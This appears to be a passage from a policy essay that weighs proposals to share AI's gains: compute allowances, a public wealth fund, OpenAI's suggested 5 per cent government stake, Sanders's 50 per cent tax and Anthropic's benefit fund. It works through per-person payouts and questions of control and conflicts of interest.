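Altman also argues that scarce compute will go to the rich. In Rev's transcript of the BlackRock summit, he says that OpenAI had always been short of capacity. Suppose rich customers bid the price of tokens up from $1 to $5 per million. A fixed payment of $1,000 would then buy 200 million tokens instead of a billion, while someone who receives a billion tokens directly could still use all of them. But if the government pays out 40 per cent of AI revenue in cash, and companies sell as many tokens as before, a $1,000 payment rises to $5,000 and still buys a billion tokens. A government can therefore protect people by linking cash payments to the price of AI, without handing out compute.

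Epoch AI also doubts that a shortage would shut most people out of AI. It expects the price of the best models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones, which would soon be as good as today's best models. The accountant might still be at a disadvantage if she competed with firms that could afford the newest model.

A share she could sell might not fix this. At $5 per million tokens, her billion tokens would be worth $5,000, and if she was behind on the rent, she would probably sell them to one of those firms. She would have more money, but the rich would still have the compute. If resale were banned, she would keep the compute but couldn't use it to pay the rent.

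## Who would control what people are given, and what has OpenAI offered?

Altman's first example was a slice of GPT-7, which only OpenAI could supply. Anyone who relied on that slice would depend on OpenAI to keep it useful. OpenAI's formal proposals since then have treated ownership and access to AI separately. They would give people a stake in company shares and, at most, a basic level of AI use.

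### A claim on one company's product

Suppose the accountant uses her slice to run a small bookkeeping business. OpenAI would decide which version of the model she gets, what she may use it for and when to retire it. If the company suspended her account, she would lose both her business and her safety net.

A recipient might not get the newest model. In mid-2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Under that limit, people with a slice of GPT-5.6 would have had to wait to use it.

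The supplier would gain customers, who would learn to use its products, store their work there and perhaps pay for more. Giving away compute can also cost a company much less than giving away money. If tokens that sell for $1,000 cost $400 to produce, giving them away costs the company $400 when its chips would otherwise stand idle, but the full $1,000 when the data centre is full and the gift displaces a paying customer. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI offered researchers grants of up to $100,000 in cash but up to $1 million in credits for its API, which lets other software use its models.

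Weeks makes the political version of this objection, warning that private schemes risk "replacing democratic citizenship with corporate dependency". Voters can replace the legislature that sets the size of a government cheque, but customers have no vote on a company's terms of service. People can also spend the cheque on a campaign against whoever paid the tax. Weeks also quotes Bonnie Watson Coleman, a member of Congress who has introduced a basic-income bill, on why technology executives talk about basic income: "I don't think it's out of charity. It's out of business."

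Altman's version allowed people to sell their compute, so Weeks is less convincing when she writes, "You can't pay rent with compute." Her main complaint is about who would run the scheme, but a legislature could run a compute scheme too, giving everyone a legal right to a set amount of compute and letting them choose the supplier, much as a voucher lets parents choose a school. The accountant could then leave a company whose terms she disliked, provided she could take her work with her. OpenAI supports that condition. *The Participation Economy* (2026), its paper addressed to G20 ministers, recommends that people be able to move their data and AI agents' workflows between providers, because "concentrated intelligence can become concentrated power".

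A right of this kind would remove most of the dependence on a single company. It would help less if only three or four companies could build the best models and all of them imposed similar terms. Like a cash income, it would also last only as long as the law did.

### What citizens would control

Trammell and Ho rank schemes for sharing wealth after AGI by how much control they give people over capital. Philanthropy gives them none. A cash income gives them very little, because they can only vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public fund gives them more, because the state can also vote as a shareholder and collects dividends wherever a company moves. People have more control if they own shares themselves, because they vote and receive dividends directly. They would have the most control if each citizen owned some equipment and had a switch that could shut it down.

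The switch would serve the same purpose as a strike. Workers have bargaining power partly because they can stop working. If robots did all the work, people would have no labour to withhold, and a government might eventually stop supporting them. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has very little market value.

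The ranking does not include compute, and its position would depend on the form it took. Usage credits would belong with philanthropy if a company handed them out voluntarily, and beside a cash income if the law guaranteed them. Credits would be useless for a strike, because if millions of people left theirs unused, the company could sell the computing time to somebody else. A permanent right to a percentage of all compute, including the right to leave it idle, would rank much higher, close to shares that people own themselves.

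Owning the chips would be different again.

| | Usage credit | Company share | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder can do | Run the supplier's models | Collect any dividends, sell the share and usually vote | Run any model she has the right to use, rent the chip out or sell it |
| What others still decide | The model, the limits and the terms of use | How managers run the company | Which models developers make available, and the price of electricity |
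| How it can lose value | The supplier retires the model or cuts its prices | The company does badly | Newer chips do the same work more cheaply |

A chip gives its owner the most direct control, but few people could do much with one because it needs electricity, cooling and a model to run. Most owners would have to hire a data-centre company and would then depend on its contract. Chips also become outdated within years. A company can use its profits to replace them, so shares would be better for someone who wants a lasting income. Someone who mainly fears that a supplier will cut her off would have more reason to want the chip.

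### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund could invest in AI companies and the wider range of firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that the company did not specify where the fund's first assets would come from, and suggests the tax Altman proposed in 2021, 2.5 per cent a year paid in shares, as one possibility. OpenAI called all its ideas "early and exploratory", and its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants in August to 14 independent projects that would test or challenge them.

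In the April paper, OpenAI argued that people need access to AI to take part in the economy, much as they need literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. But it offered less than a slice of GPT-7. In the passages Gardels quotes, OpenAI says that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", some of which may need controls for safety. The company had made the same distinction when it argued for a "Right to AI" in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*. It said everyone should have a strong baseline, but that this did not mean "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems".

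*The Participation Economy*, published in September, comes closer to sharing compute. OpenAI asks governments to ensure that small businesses, schools, researchers and independent workers can get capable models and "sufficient inference", meaning enough computing time to run them. It also suggests compute credits for people starting businesses. These would be subsidies for particular groups rather than an equal share for everyone, and OpenAI gives no amount. If governments bought the credits from OpenAI, taxpayers' money would go to the company and help it gain users.

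Tech Policy Press called the April paper a "policymercial", or marketing copy presented as policy, citing a section that asks policymakers to help workers start companies using AI but doesn't specify a role for state or federal government. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the paper was "a real improvement" on OpenAI's earlier ones and praised its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry and receives money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom Weeks quotes, sees a contradiction in technology leaders proposing programmes that need a strong state while pushing for a smaller one.

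Gardels also suspects OpenAI of self-interest, but he thinks the paper deserves attention because politicians have produced nothing as comprehensive. That seems fair, since OpenAI's motives don't make a public fund a bad idea, though they are a good reason to ask how much the company would contribute.

### The 5 per cent stake

Altman had offered an answer to that question in 2025, before the paper came out, when he proposed giving the Trump administration shares in OpenAI, according to Semafor. He imagined a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children.

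In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. According to Tom's Hardware, which relayed the news, Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same percentage into a fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI would donate its shares. The report named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, but The Next Web (2026) said none of them had commented publicly. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the conversations "very preliminary", and any deal would probably need an act of Congress.

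Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, which makes 5 per cent of it worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million US residents. For every $1 trillion of company value, the calculation is:

$1 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 340 million = $147 each.

That is the value of the holding, which the public would receive once. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, each person's yearly payment would be $5.88. Even this may be optimistic, because fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money.

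| Total value of the AI companies | 5% stake, per resident | Yearly payment from 5% | Yearly payment from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion (OpenAI alone) | $125 | $5 | $50 |
| $1 trillion | $147 | $6 | $59 |
| $10 trillion | $1,471 | $59 | $588 |
| $17 trillion | $2,500 | $100 | $1,000 |
| $170 trillion | $25,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The contributing companies would have to be worth $170 trillion for a 5 per cent stake to pay everyone $1,000 a year. That is more than twice the value of all US listed companies at the end of 2025. Norway's oil fund gives a sense of how much a country must save before its fund matters to household budgets. Weeks puts the fund at roughly $2 trillion, or about $360,000 per Norwegian, and Norway spends the payouts on public services.

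### Half of the companies instead

Senator Bernie Sanders would take ten times as much. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he announced in early June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). The companies would pay in shares. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that if these companies grow as fast as many analysts expect, the fund and its benefits to the public will grow with them. Fortune reported that Altman told Sanders he could not support 50 per cent.

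Existing shareholders would lose half of their stake at once, whereas Altman's 2021 fund would have spread that loss over 28 years. A tax levied only once would not reduce the reward for building the next data centre, but investors might expect a second one and so have less reason to put up new money.

Even a half stake in OpenAI would pay each resident only about $50 a year at the company's March valuation. Both plans therefore depend on AI companies becoming far more valuable than they were in 2026. That might well happen if AI took over most paid work, which is also when people would most need the money. But before then, an accountant could lose her job while the fund was still paying her very little.

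### Owning the companies it regulates

Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of a new model. It might approve a dangerous model because a ban would reduce the value of its shares. If every leading developer contributed the same percentage, the government would have less reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals, but it could still favour the industry as a whole.

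But the government already has a financial interest in these companies. Federal corporate tax takes 21 per cent of taxable profits, more than a 5 per cent shareholder could expect to receive. A small stake would therefore add only modestly to the conflict of interest, while Sanders's 50 per cent stake would add a lot. An independent fund with non-voting shares would keep regulators further from the investment, but it would give up the votes that, according to Trammell and Ho, make a public fund more powerful than a cash income.

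A stake might also lead lenders to assume that the government would rescue OpenAI if it got into trouble. They could then lend to it too cheaply, and taxpayers would carry part of the risk. Government stakes in companies have recently become more common. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports about 30 announced deals, including one that made the government the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, with 10 per cent. But the United States rescued banks in 2008 without first owning shares in them, because it feared the harm their collapse would do to everyone else. OpenAI's size and debts would probably affect the likelihood of a rescue more than a donated 5 per cent stake would.

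Futurism objects that a public wealth fund would tie people's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts. The fund in OpenAI's April paper could reduce this risk by investing in many kinds of company. A fund that held only donated AI shares would have to sell some of them to do the same, and the public would then miss part of the gain if AI companies grew faster than others.

### Gifts of shares and of compute

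In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a fund of its own, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, for a total of 15 per cent. If every rise is measured from the baseline, it would allow 18, for a total of 41 per cent.

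The fund might give money to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people, and Anthropic mentions helping workers whom AI could harm as one possible use. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the public would have no legal claim on the shares and no say in how it spends the money. This arrangement falls under philanthropy in Trammell and Ho's ranking.

Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*, reported in July that Gwynne Shotwell, the president of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, planned to give one SpaceX share to each of more than 2 million children, mainly in lower-income Texas families. The gift would make the children part-owners of the company. A share was then worth $165, more than each American's portion of 5 per cent of OpenAI.

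Companies also give away compute already, on a much larger scale if free chatbots count. OpenAI says that about one in six internet users worldwide uses ChatGPT each week, many of them without paying. Fortune reported that Anthropic has promised free Claude credits and $10,000 grants to at least 400 organisations that host fellows in its Claude Corps programme. Governments may also help distribute AI. OpenAI (2025) said that its OpenAI for Countries partnerships would help nations build data centres and provide a customised ChatGPT for their citizens. Those citizens would get to use one company's product, but they would not have the right Altman described in 2024 to sell their share.
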